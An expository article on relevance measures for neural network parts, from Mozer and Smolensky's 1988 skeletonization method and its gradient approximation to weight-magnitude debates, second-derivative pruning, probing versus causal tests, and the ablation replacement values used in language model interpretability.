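# Relevance measures for explaining the internal representations of neural networks

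## What a relevance measure is, and why connection weights are not enough

A relevance measure scores one part of an artificial neural network by how much removing that part increases the network's error. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky proposed such a measure in a 1988 conference paper called *Skeletonization*. They used it to find and remove units that a small network could do without, until the network was simple enough to describe by a rule. Researchers now apply the same idea to language models, which have far more parts. Researchers need such measures because, although designers choose how a network learns, what it has learned is spread over a long list of unlabeled numbers.

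### Networks, errors and gradients

A neural network consists of units, each of which outputs a single number. The units form layers. Input units hold the data, output units hold the answer, and the units in between are hidden units. Every connection from one unit to another has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. A hidden or output unit adds up its weighted inputs and puts the sum through a fixed curve f:

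o_j = f( Σ_i w_ji × o_i )

Here o_i is the output of unit i and w_ji is the weight of the connection from i to j. Mozer and Smolensky used a sigmoid for f, an S-shaped curve that flattens out for very large positive and negative sums. A unit on the flat part of the curve is saturated, meaning that more input hardly changes its output. Units usually also have a bias, a constant added to the sum regardless of the input.

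The error, E, measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones over a set of examples. In a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), the error is larger when the model assigned less probability to the token that actually followed. Training lowers the error using the gradient, which contains, for each weight, the rate at which the error changes when that weight changes slightly. If this rate is 0.5, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the error by about 0.005, so the training procedure lowers the weight a little. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one sweep, from the output layer back towards the input.

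Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position in the text, and this running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention heads carry information between positions: a head works out how much each position should draw on each of the others, takes a weighted average of what they hold, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately. It passes the vector through a wide row of hidden units, often called neurons, and adds the outcome to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of these models, write the result as a plain sum:

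stream after layer ℓ = input vectors + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

A head is therefore one term in a sum, and an experimenter can remove it by deleting that term. Later parts then receive a different input, so their terms change too. The formula omits layer normalisation, which divides the vector by its spread before the next part receives it.

### The definition of relevance

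Which inputs and hidden units does a given network's performance depend on? Mozer and Smolensky answered by comparing the network with a unit and the same network without it. For unit i, the relevance is

ρ_i = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the error on the training set. If the error is 2 with the unit in place and 7 without it, ρ is 5. A ρ near zero means that the network loses nothing when this one unit goes. A negative ρ means that it does better without the unit, and this does happen in large models. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scored the 256 "experts" of the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which are alternative MLP blocks among which the model chooses for each token. When they removed the expert that contributed least to arithmetic, accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose slightly above its original 65%.

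The score depends on the network, the set of examples and the error function. Computing ρ exactly is slow because it requires one pass through the training set for each unit, so Mozer and Smolensky estimated it from a derivative.

### Four ways in which large weights mislead

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read its weights directly. But Mozer and Smolensky gave four reasons why a unit with many large outgoing weights need not matter, even though it looks important.

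The effects of the connections may cancel. Suppose that unit h feeds units j and k with a weight of 10 each, that j and k pass on whatever they receive, and that the output unit adds j with weight 1 and k with weight −1. When h outputs 1, and then when someone removes it, its contribution to the output is

with h: 1 × (10 × 1) − 1 × (10 × 1) = 0
without h: 1 × (10 × 0) − 1 × (10 × 0) = 0

Weights of 1,000 in place of the 10s would give the same result.

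The receiving units may be saturated. On the logistic curve, a common sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1, a unit whose other inputs add up to 10 outputs 0.99995, and another 5 from unit h raises that by less than 0.00005. Or the connections further on may be small. If a receiving unit j has an outgoing weight of 0.001, h may push j from one end of its range to the other and still barely change the input to the next layer.

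Finally, the unit may be nearly constant. A unit that outputs 0.9 on every input, through a weight of 10, always adds 9 to the next sum, just as a bias of 9 would. The unit carries no information about the input, yet its ρ may be large, because deleting the unit also removes the 9. Whether it counts as relevant depends on what the experimenter replaces it with.

How often weights mislead depends on the network. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and compared the average size of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with the neuron's contribution to accuracy. They measured this contribution by removing neurons in many combinations and averaging the difference each one made, a quantity known in game theory as the Shapley value. In networks of about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, the two measures showed almost no correlation.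 The correlation was stronger in larger networks, and it was high at every size when training included L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. One explanation they offer is that the penalty drives weights that contribute little towards zero, so the weights that stay large belong to neurons that are important for the task. The warning of 1988 is thus sound for some networks and overcautious for others, but there is no sure way to tell which from the weights alone.

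*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a stranger case in the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One neuron in the last layer has the fifteenth largest weights of any neuron in the model but the smallest direct effect on the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. Despite its resemblance to the 1988 case of small later connections, this neuron does affect the model's predictions, through a later operation that its own weights do not show. Its large output inflates the residual stream, layer normalisation then divides everything by a bigger number, and the predictions become less confident. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern for neurons of this type. They strongly affect how widely the model spreads its probabilities but have little effect on which tokens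 rank highest. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that these neurons are inactive in GPT-2 models fine-tuned to run without layer normalisation.

### Responding, decoding and use

The relevance measure ρ concerns only how the network uses a unit. This is separate from what the unit responds to and what information someone can decode from it, though people also infer how the network uses a unit from these other properties.

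To learn what a unit responds to, a researcher shows the network many inputs and records when the unit's output is high. A neuron might be strongly active at the word "blue" and silent elsewhere. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared this kind of selectivity with importance in image classifiers. It measured selectivity by comparing a unit's average activity on its preferred class of image with its average activity on the other classes, and importance by ablation, which means silencing units and measuring the fall in accuracy. According to the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), there was little relationship between the two, and units with no clear preference were as likely as selective units to be critical.

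*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied within months, reporting that highly selective units are crucial for recognising specific classes, even though selectivity predicts overall accuracy poorly. The two findings are compatible because removing a unit that matters for one class among many can sharply reduce accuracy on that class while barely changing the average. The dispute was therefore partly about whether to define ρ using the error on a single class or the average error.

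The strength of a unit's response is also an unreliable guide to how much the unit contributes to the output. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) to continue a chaotic time series. One unit's activity fluctuated only faintly, but the unit made a large contribution to the output because of how later operations transformed its signal.

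Decoding requires a second, smaller model called a probe, a classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal outputs. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take a probe's success as a sign of how good or how readable the network's representations are. But the probe is not part of the network, which may contain nothing that does the same job. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

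Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read from a single network's internal states and what affects its answer. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens, to count black shapes until it made no mistakes. Then they ran it on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape erased. In the middle layers, they copied the internal state at the surviving shape's patch from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although the patch showed the same shape in both images and a probe at that depth recovered the count only poorly. In the last layers, a probe read the count from such patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying them did not change the answer. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, though the experiment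 used only one small model and artificial images.

Evidence from a language model supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer falsely. They split the model's internal state into thousands of features (directions in the space of its activity) and ranked them by how closely each aligned with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to each. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. When the rankings were derived from half of the data and tested on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only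 features flipped 8.5%, so the probe-only features also had some effect. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a different kind of model, built to solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. It found that many properties of the puzzle were easy to decode, but removing the directions identified by the probes did about as little harm as removing random ones.

An experimenter tests whether a network uses a part by removing or changing it and measuring the result, and ρ is the simplest such test. If two units carry the same signal and either would suffice, each has a ρ of zero, so Barez and colleagues warn against treating an unchanged output as proof that the model does not use something. A high ρ also doesn't show what the part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with zebra finches. Briefly silencing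 one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song at once, while permanently destroying the region causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream, so an observer who saw only the first experiment would overestimate the region's role.

### What Mozer and Smolensky wanted from it

Mozer and Smolensky cared about use because they intended to delete units. A network with fewer units has fewer adjustable numbers and so fewer ways of fitting its training examples, which they hoped would make it generalise better to new ones. They also wanted faster learning. Networks with many hidden units learn quickly but can settle on any of many generalisations, whereas small ones learn slowly but tend to generalise better. Starting large and trimming afterwards might give both benefits. Other researchers at the time were adding penalties to the error so that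 needless weights would shrink towards zero during training. Mozer and Smolensky found these penalties hard to balance against the error, and they also wanted an explicit score that would identify the most important units.

Their remaining aim was to describe a network's behaviour with a few rules instead of an enormous number of parameters. For that purpose, they wrote, one may prefer a simple network that is right on 95% of cases to a complex one that is right on all of them. In their example, a network has four on-off inputs, A to D, and must switch its output on when A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. Training produces one hidden unit that handles the rule and another that handles the exception. Without the exception unit, the network computes only "A and B", which gives the right answer on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. That rule is easy to remember, but it is wrong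 about what the full network does when every input is off.

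## Computing a unit's relevance with Mozer and Smolensky's method

Measuring relevance directly takes one pass through the training set for each unit, so 100 units and 10,000 examples require a million presentations. Mozer and Smolensky needed new scores after every round of trimming. They also noted that direct measurement is harder when the training set is not fixed or the experimenter does not know it. Their method replaces these passes with one extra backward sweep through the intact network.

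### From removing a unit to closing a gate

The method starts by giving each input and hidden unit i a gate α_i, which multiplies the unit's output on its way to the next layer:

o_j = f( Σ_i w_ji × α_i × o_i )

At α_i = 1 the unit works normally. At α_i = 0 it passes nothing on, which amounts to removing it. With all other gates at 1, the relevance of unit i is therefore

ρ_i = E(α_i = 0) − E(α_i = 1)

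So far this only restates the definition, but a gate also has settings between 0 and 1. At each setting, −∂E/∂α_i is the rate at which the error falls as the gate opens a little further. Adding up these small falls from fully closed to fully open gives the whole difference:

ρ_i = ∫₀¹ ( −∂E/∂α_i ) dα_i

On a graph with α_i along the bottom and −∂E/∂α_i up the side, ρ_i is the area under the curve between 0 and 1. This is still exact. The approximation is to take the height of the curve at its right-hand end and assume that it is the same all the way along:

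ρ̂_i = −∂E/∂α_i, evaluated at α_i = 1

The estimate is exact if the curve is flat, meaning that the error falls at a steady rate as the gate opens. ρ̂ is too small if the curve falls from left to right and too large if it rises. Later methods such as integrated gradients sample the curve at several points instead of one.

The height at α_i = 1 is cheap to compute. Opening a gate by 1% has the same effect on the next layer as raising the unit's output by 1%, so for each training example

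−∂E/∂α_i = −o_i × ∂E/∂o_i

Backpropagation already computes ∂E/∂o_i for hidden units when calculating the weight gradients. If a unit outputs 0.8 on some example, and the error falls at a rate of 0.5 as that output rises, the example contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the unit's ρ̂. The formula uses only the gates' normal setting, so there is no need to close any of them. Mozer and Smolensky described the gates as "just a bit of notational convenience".

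The complete procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network with ordinary backpropagation on the squared error until every output lies within a chosen margin of its target.
2. Run the training examples with every unit in place, and measure the absolute error, the sum of |target − output| over all examples and output units.
3. Send this second error backwards through the network in a sweep of its own, and compute −∂E/∂α_i for every input and hidden unit.
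4. Blend the result with the previous estimate: new ρ̂_i = 0.8 × old ρ̂_i + 0.2 × (−∂E/∂α_i).

Mozer and Smolensky added the last step, the running average, because the derivative fluctuated strongly over time. Averaging gave a steadier estimate and better results. An old estimate keeps about half of its influence after three updates and about a tenth after ten. The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign that their definition of ρ̂ requires in front of the derivative, so using it as printed would rank the units in reverse order.

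### Why squared error gives the wrong answer

The method trains the network with the squared error but computes relevance with the absolute error, because the derivative of the squared error can estimate a unit's relevance poorly. Suppose that a unit's output a is the network's answer and that the target is 1. With a gate α on the unit, the answer is αa and the squared error is (1 − αa)². Closing the gate raises this error from (1 − a)² to 1, while the derivative at α = 1 gives an estimate of 2a(1 − a) for the increase. With the absolute error, |1 − αa|, both the true relevance and the estimate equal a.

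| Unit's output a | True ρ, squared error | ρ̂, squared error | ρ and ρ̂, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.095 | 0.95 |

The unit that brings the answer closest to the target is the most relevant of the three, but it gets the lowest estimate under squared error, because squared error changes more slowly near the target. For a = 0.95, −∂E/∂α falls linearly from 1.9 when the gate is closed to 0.095 when it is open. The unit's relevance is the area under this line, which is almost 1, but ρ̂ depends only on the value when the gate is open. Absolute error falls at a constant rate all the way to the target, so its curve is flat and the estimate is exact.

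The same problem affects whole networks, and it gets worse the better they are trained. Opening gate i slightly is equivalent to scaling up all of unit i's outgoing weights by the same proportion. The derivative for the gate is therefore a sum of the derivatives for those weights, each multiplied by its weight:

∂E/∂α_i = Σ_j w_ji × ∂E/∂w_ji

At an exact minimum of the training error E, every ∂E/∂w_ji is zero. The sum is then zero too, so ρ̂ computed from the training error would be zero for every unit, whether or not the unit is useful. Computing ρ̂ from an error that training has not minimised avoids this.

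Absolute error removes only one of two causes of underestimation. The other is saturation, where the output unit's sigmoid is nearly flat. No choice of error function can fix this, because the flatness is in the network itself. Suppose the output unit has a sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1 (the hyperbolic tangent), the target is 1, and the gated unit supplies all of the output unit's input, which is 3. The output is 0.995. Without the gated unit, the input and output are both 0, so the absolute error rises from 0.005 to 1 and ρ is 0.995. But the sigmoid's slope at 3 is only 0.0099, so ρ̂ is 3 × 0.0099, or about 0.03.

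### The cue salience experiment

Mozer and Smolensky first tried the measure on a task whose inputs differed in how strongly they correlated with the desired output. The network had four inputs (A to D), one hidden unit and one output, and they trained it on ten patterns whose values were either −1 or 1. Input A always matched the desired output. Input B had a correlation of 0.6 with it, which corresponds to matching on eight of the ten patterns when both values are equally common. Input C had a correlation of 0.2, and input D had none. The task does not need a hidden unit, but they included one so that they could use the same three-layer design in all their experiments.

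They trained the network 100 times from different random starting weights and averaged the results. In runs where the hidden unit's connection to the output was negative, they flipped the signs of the input weights before averaging, because mirror-image solutions would otherwise have cancelled out.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the desired output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
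| Weight from input to hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| True relevance ρ | 5.36 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Estimated relevance ρ̂ | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations because backpropagation strengthens any connection that helps to reduce the error, and B and C do help early in training. But the trained network hardly depends on them. With the average weights, A contributes 3.15 to the hidden unit's sum, while B and C together contribute at most 2.06, so A determines the answer even when both differ from it. Removing B leaves the answers unchanged. If A is removed instead, B determines the answer, which is then wrong on the two patterns where B does not match. A completely wrong answer produces an error of 2, so two of them, plus weaker outputs on the other patterns, would roughly account for a ρ of 5.36.

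The estimate correctly singles out A, but its value of 0.46 is less than a tenth of the true relevance. Saturation would produce such a gap, since a trained network with outputs close to −1 or 1 is working on the flat parts of its activation curves. Mozer and Smolensky called the two profiles qualitatively identical, which is fair for the contrast between A and the other inputs. But the order of the minor inputs is B, C, D by true relevance and C, D, B by the estimate. Taken at face value, the negative ρ̂ for B means that the network would do better without B.

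This wouldn't matter to someone who wanted to cut the inputs down to one, but it matters more to anyone who treats ρ̂ as an amount. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999), a textbook on training such networks, describes the method as deleting a unit once its ρ̂ falls below a threshold. Since ρ̂ can be less than a tenth of the error that deleting the unit would cause, deciding how much extra error is acceptable is not enough to set the threshold.

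The experiment is also weaker evidence against weights than it first appears, because ranking the inputs by weight would also have put A first and D last. The weights do mislead about proportions, because B's weight is 39% as large as A's but its relevance is only about 1% of A's. Someone who read only the weights would conclude that the network relied substantially on B, although removing B would barely increase the network's error.

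### The rule and its exception

The second experiment measured the relevance of hidden units, and it shows that the choice of error function can affect how units are ranked. It used the four-input task described earlier, with "A and B" as the rule and "all inputs off" as the exception. Over 100 runs, the average ρ̂ was 1.49 for the hidden unit that handled the rule and 0.17 for the one that handled the exception, with standard errors of 0.003 and 0.005.

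Mozer and Smolensky explained the difference by saying that the rule unit accounts for fifteen cases and the exception unit for one. The difference is smaller if we count the errors caused by losing each unit. Of the 16 possible inputs, four have both A and B on, one has everything off, and the remaining eleven require the output to stay off. A network that computed only the rule would be right on 15 inputs, and one that computed only the exception would be right on 12, because it too would stay off for the eleven. Losing the rule therefore causes four errors, and losing the exception causes one. ρ̂ correctly ranks the rule unit higher, but its ratio of nearly 9 to 1 matches neither 15 to 1 nor 4 to 1.

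When Mozer and Smolensky repeated the measurement with squared error, the order reversed, with 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. The network always learned the exception last, so when training stopped, its output was further from the target on that input than on the other fifteen. The derivative of the squared error multiplies each example's contribution by twice its remaining error, which gives the exception extra influence. Suppose the error is 0.01 on each of the four inputs that the rule switches on and 0.1 on the exception. The multipliers are 0.02 for each of the four inputs and 0.2 for the exception, which is more than the other four combined.

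The published scores fit this explanation. Switching from absolute to squared error divided the rule unit's score by about 51 but the exception unit's by only about five, as one would expect if the remaining error was some ten times larger on the exception. Because of the reversal, someone trimming the network by its squared-error scores would delete the rule unit and keep the exception unit, leaving a network that got four inputs wrong instead of one.

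### Would the weights have done as well?

Segee and Carter (1991) raised an early objection in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*. They agreed that ρ̂ correlates well with true relevance but considered it unnecessary, since the size of a unit's weights predicted relevance just as reliably and needed no extra pass through the network. They accepted that a unit of low relevance could have large weights in principle, but reported that this did not seem to happen in practice.

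They mainly studied damage to networks. They trained networks with one input, one output and between 150 and 250 weights to reproduce a sine wave from 50 evenly spaced points. They also trained copies from the same starting weights, but pruned these by removing the unit with the lowest estimated relevance after every 500 of the 30,000 training passes. Then they set each weight to zero in turn and recorded the rise in error. In one pair, pruning had reduced 180 weights to 62. Nearly all of the remaining weights had a counterpart of similar size in the unpruned network, and none was smaller than about 0.3, so removing units by relevance had in effect removed the small weights. Reed and Marks describe the successful predictor more precisely as the variance of the weights coming into a unit, whereas Mozer and Smolensky's warning was about outgoing weights.

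The test left out the situations in which weights are most likely to mislead. A network with a single input cannot have a redundant input like B in the cue salience experiment. In the networks with only one hidden layer, each hidden unit has just one outgoing connection, so its effects on different receiving units cannot cancel. The damage was also limited to single weights, as Segee (1992), in *Characterizing and Improving the Fault Tolerance of Artificial Neural Networks*, confirms. That dissertation describes another pair, in which pruning cut a hidden layer from 100 units to 30 without much change in how the network responded to damage, and concludes that only a fairly small number of weights significantly affected the result. The networks were therefore oversized, and in the later experiments with digit-recognition networks of different sizes, weights and contribution agreed most closely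 in oversized networks.

Newer work suggests the objection is partly right, but only under certain conditions. One condition is how training distributes computation among the units. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add numbers modulo 31, as on a clock with 31 hours. After training with backpropagation and a standard optimiser, about 84 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer had tiny outgoing weights. In a network like this, weight size is a reasonable guide to which units do nothing.

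They then changed the training so that every unit in that layer received a gradient of the same size. The networks learned the same way of adding, but now almost all the units had similar outgoing weights. To measure how evenly a quantity is spread over n units, Sager and colleagues used the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ_j a_j)² / (n × Σ_j a_j²)

where a_j is the quantity for unit j. The ratio is 1 if all units are equal and 1/n if only one unit has a value above zero. For the outgoing weights it was 0.99. For the change in the correct answer's score when they removed each unit, it was 0.80. The units still differed in how much the network needed them, but their weights were too alike to reveal which ones mattered.

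How well weight magnitude indicates a unit's relevance also depends on how the unit's weights are combined into a single number. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) compares four such scores, all based on incoming weights alone, for removing neurons from the language model Llama-3.2-1B. One is the standard choice, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With this score and two of the others, removing 10% of the neurons increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by two to three orders of magnitude. The fourth score, which adds the size of the largest positive weight to that of the most negative one, avoided an increase this large. Finding out which scores can preserve a model therefore requires removing neurons and measuring the error.

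Weights also don't reflect how much a unit's output varies, the last of Mozer and Smolensky's four reasons for distrusting them. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) compares scores for selecting the earlier components that matter to a given neuron. In the small, large and extra-large versions of GPT-2, a score based on weights alone performed nearly as well as one that also used the variance of each component's activity. Adding the variance visibly improved the selection in GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, probably because the variance differs more between components in those two models.

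Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked the weights of image classifiers by size and, separately, by how much accuracy fell when they set each weight to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, compared with 10% expected by chance, so size was poor at identifying the particular weights that matter. In a large network, deleting one weight changes accuracy so little that noise affects the second ranking, and they consider the comparison most reliable for their smallest network. Large weights were sensitive as a group, however. Adding the same small amount to each weight in the top tenth by size lowered one network's accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random tenth.

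### Second derivatives

Mozer and Smolensky pointed out that one could put gates on single connections instead of units, and that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure for connections. In the published version, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, dealt differently with the derivative that vanishes at the end of training. They accepted that it is zero and used the second derivative, which measures how sharply the error curves upwards when a weight moves away from its trained value. Their score, the saliency of a weight w, is

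s = ½ × h × w²

where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to w. In terms of gates, the curve of −∂E/∂α reaches a height of zero at α = 1, so ρ̂ is useless, but the curve still has a slope there. If it is a straight line, the area under it is a triangle of width 1, and s is the area of that triangle. The earlier example with one unit shows what the second derivative adds. For an output of 0.95, the squared-error estimate was 0.095, and half the second derivative with respect to the gate is 0.9025. Their sum is 0.9975, the true relevance.

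The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the error is close to quadratic, and that the effects of deleting several weights add up. Le Cun and colleagues tested it on a network for reading handwritten digits with about 2,600 adjustable parameters. Deleting the least salient parameters first raised the error far less than deleting the smallest ones first. The predicted rise in error was close to the real one for the first 800 or so deletions, after which interactions between the deleted parameters made the prediction too low. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters with almost no increase in error.

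Reed and Marks object that the formula is reliable only for small changes, and setting a weight to zero is not always a small change. In their own test, low saliencies predicted the effect of deletion well at first but less well once the network was partly pruned, even after they retrained it and recalculated the saliencies. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, challenge the assumption that deletions do not interact. Their alternative accounts for how every pair of weights jointly affects the error and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. This requires a table with one entry for each pair, or about 450,000 entries for a network of only 671 weights.

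Such a table is not feasible for a language model, but the simpler score of Le Cun and colleagues remains in use. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimate h without extra computation from the running average of squared gradients that the optimiser already keeps. They compared three ways of choosing which weights to delete from OPT-125M, a small language model, while training continued. With 90% of the weights deleted and all weights ranked together, perplexity was 43.8 for the second-derivative score, 54.3 for the first-derivative score and 54.8 for weight size. With 70% deleted, the first-derivative score did worst, at 36.5, compared with 34.5 for weight size and 30.8 for the second-derivative score. The first-derivative score used the gradient of the training error, the quantity that training drives towards zero. The comparison did not include Mozer and Smolensky's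 remedy of measuring relevance with a different error.

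## Choosing the output, the inputs and the replacement value

The definition of ρ doesn't specify which error to measure, which inputs to use or what value replaces the part's output. Mozer and Smolensky measured the absolute error on the training set and replaced the output with zero. Language model researchers often choose differently, and the same part can score high under one set of choices and zero under another.

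### The output

An error can measure the distance from the correct answers or from the intact network's answers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the intact network's answers. The intact network's error is then zero, so ρ cannot be negative. They describe a network that computes a nearly optimal prediction and then adds noise, which changes its answers but makes them no better or worse on average. The part that adds the noise has a ρ of zero if the error is measured from the correct answers, but a positive ρ if it is measured from the intact network's answers.

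Relevance can be measured against the correct answers, as Mozer and Smolensky did, to find what the network's performance depends on, or against the network's own answers, to explain everything it does, including its mistakes. Li and Janson point out that a network may give up some accuracy on one task to do better elsewhere. The parts responsible look harmful when judged only by correct answers on that task, and an explanation that left them out would describe a network that does better on the task than the real one. Using the network's own answers also takes fewer examples to get a steady estimate, because the intact model supplies a probability for every token, whereas a text shows only one of the many tokens that could have come next.

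Researchers who study a single behaviour often replace the error with a score for one answer, or with the difference between two answers' scores. A standard test is indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". Suppose that only three continuations are possible and that some part adds 2 to the logit of each name:

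| | John | Mary | the | John minus Mary | Probability of John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the part | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Without the part | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 26% |

The part is highly relevant to the probability of "John" because it makes the model expect a name, but it is irrelevant to the difference between the logits of "John" and "Mary" because it doesn't affect which name the model expects. Conversely, a part that only lowers Mary's logit changes the difference but not John's logit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scores parts by the log-probability of the correct answer, while *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between two logits, so their scores measure different things even on the same test sentences.

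### The inputs

As with the selective units in image classifiers, averaging over the whole training set gives a low score to parts that matter for only a few inputs. Measuring on a single task avoids this, but the score then applies only to that task.

Even the sign of a measured effect can depend on the choice of inputs. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that had become active in language models after training for reasoning, and set a handful of them to zero. In a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 53.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but fell from 81.9% to 78.3% on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. The AIME figure comes from only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to four more correct answers and may be partly due to chance.

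A high score on one task also doesn't show that a part is specific to that task. Li and Subramani tested this in five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each task, they collected the attention heads and MLP layers that ranked in the top 10%, by a gradient-based estimate, on at least half of the examples. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. With a different estimate, the gap was 5.4 points. For sets of individual neurons, the gaps with the two estimates were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Many heads and MLP layers thus matter for the task under study because they matter for nearly everything, and researchers can only find this out by also measuring other tasks.

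Matched pairs narrow the inputs further. Each pair consists of two inputs that differ in one respect, which changes the correct answer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swap the two names in a sentence. Li and Subramani change one element of a logical expression, such as "or" to "and", so that its value flips. Activation patching then runs the model on the original input while overwriting one part's output with the output it has on the partner:

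effect of part n = average over pairs of [ L(original, with n's output from the partner) − L(original) ]

Here L is the chosen output, such as the difference between two logits. Because L measures success rather than error, a part that supports the original answer has a negative effect, which is opposite in sign to ρ.

The two inputs share their grammar, length and topic, so patching identifies the parts that carry the difference. A part whose output is the same on both inputs gets an effect of exactly zero, even if the task depends on it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found this problem in small models trained on Python code with most weights fixed at zero. In one task, the model must continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. The model has to copy the name forward to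 look up the type, but both programs in a pair use the same name, so patching misses the parts that copy it. In early experiments, patching scored better than ablation with averages, but the circuits it produced were unsatisfying on inspection.

### The replacement value

Let a_i(x) be the output of unit i on input x, and let E(a_i ← r) be the average error when r stands in for that output. Then

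ρ_i = E(a_i ← r) − E

and the common choices of r are as follows.

| Method | Replacement value r |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of a_i(x) over the inputs |
| Resample ablation | a_i(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random |
| Matched (counterfactual) ablation | a_i(x̃), where x̃ is the partner of x |
| Optimal ablation | r* = argmin_r E(a_i ← r), the constant that does least damage |

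Setting the unit to zero needs no data and has the same effect as deleting it. Using the average keeps the unit's constant contribution and removes only its variation. A resampled value is one that the unit takes in normal operation. Li and Janson proposed the optimal constant, which is used to measure how well the rest of the network could do without any information about the input from this unit. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the average.

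Two invented units show how much the choice matters. The first always outputs 0.8. It feeds the output unit through a weight of 5, and the output unit has a bias of −4, so the network's answer is x + 5 × 0.8 − 4 = x, which is correct. The second outputs 10 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest. The network answers "yes" when this output exceeds 0.5, and its answers are always correct.

| ρ of each unit | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Optimal |
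|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant unit (absolute error) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rarely active unit (share of wrong answers) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

Only replacement with zero makes the constant unit look important. Replacing the rarely active unit's output with its average makes the unit look nine times as important as replacing it with zero does, because the average is 1, which is above 0.5, so the network answers "yes" to everything. The average is guaranteed to be the best constant replacement only in special cases, such as squared error with purely linear operations after the unit.

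Replacing a value with the optimal constant never gives a higher ρ than replacing it with zero, the average or a resampled value. Zero and the average are constants, and the error under resampling is an average of the errors from many constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of those errors. Matched ablation can do less damage than the optimal constant, because the partner input shares most of its words with the original and so still contains information about it.

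### Constant units in the 1988 method

Mozer and Smolensky distrusted weights partly because of nearly constant units, yet their own gate assigns a ρ of 4 to the constant unit in the example above. Their procedure partly makes up for this, because the retraining after each deletion can undo the harm of deleting the unit by raising the output unit's bias from −4 to 0. But the procedure chooses which unit to delete before it retrains, so it keeps a constant unit with a high score and deletes others that carry information. Li and Janson note that some later pruning methods learn the constant directly, by training a bias to replace a block's output as they reduce that output to zero.

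Some values inside trained transformers barely change from one input to another. Gao and colleagues studied how one of their models predicts whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One of the numbers that an attention head uses to compute its attention appeared to be the same on every input. Fixing it at a constant raised the model's error on its general training text by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised it by 0.000147, more than five times as much.

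### Damage from unnatural values

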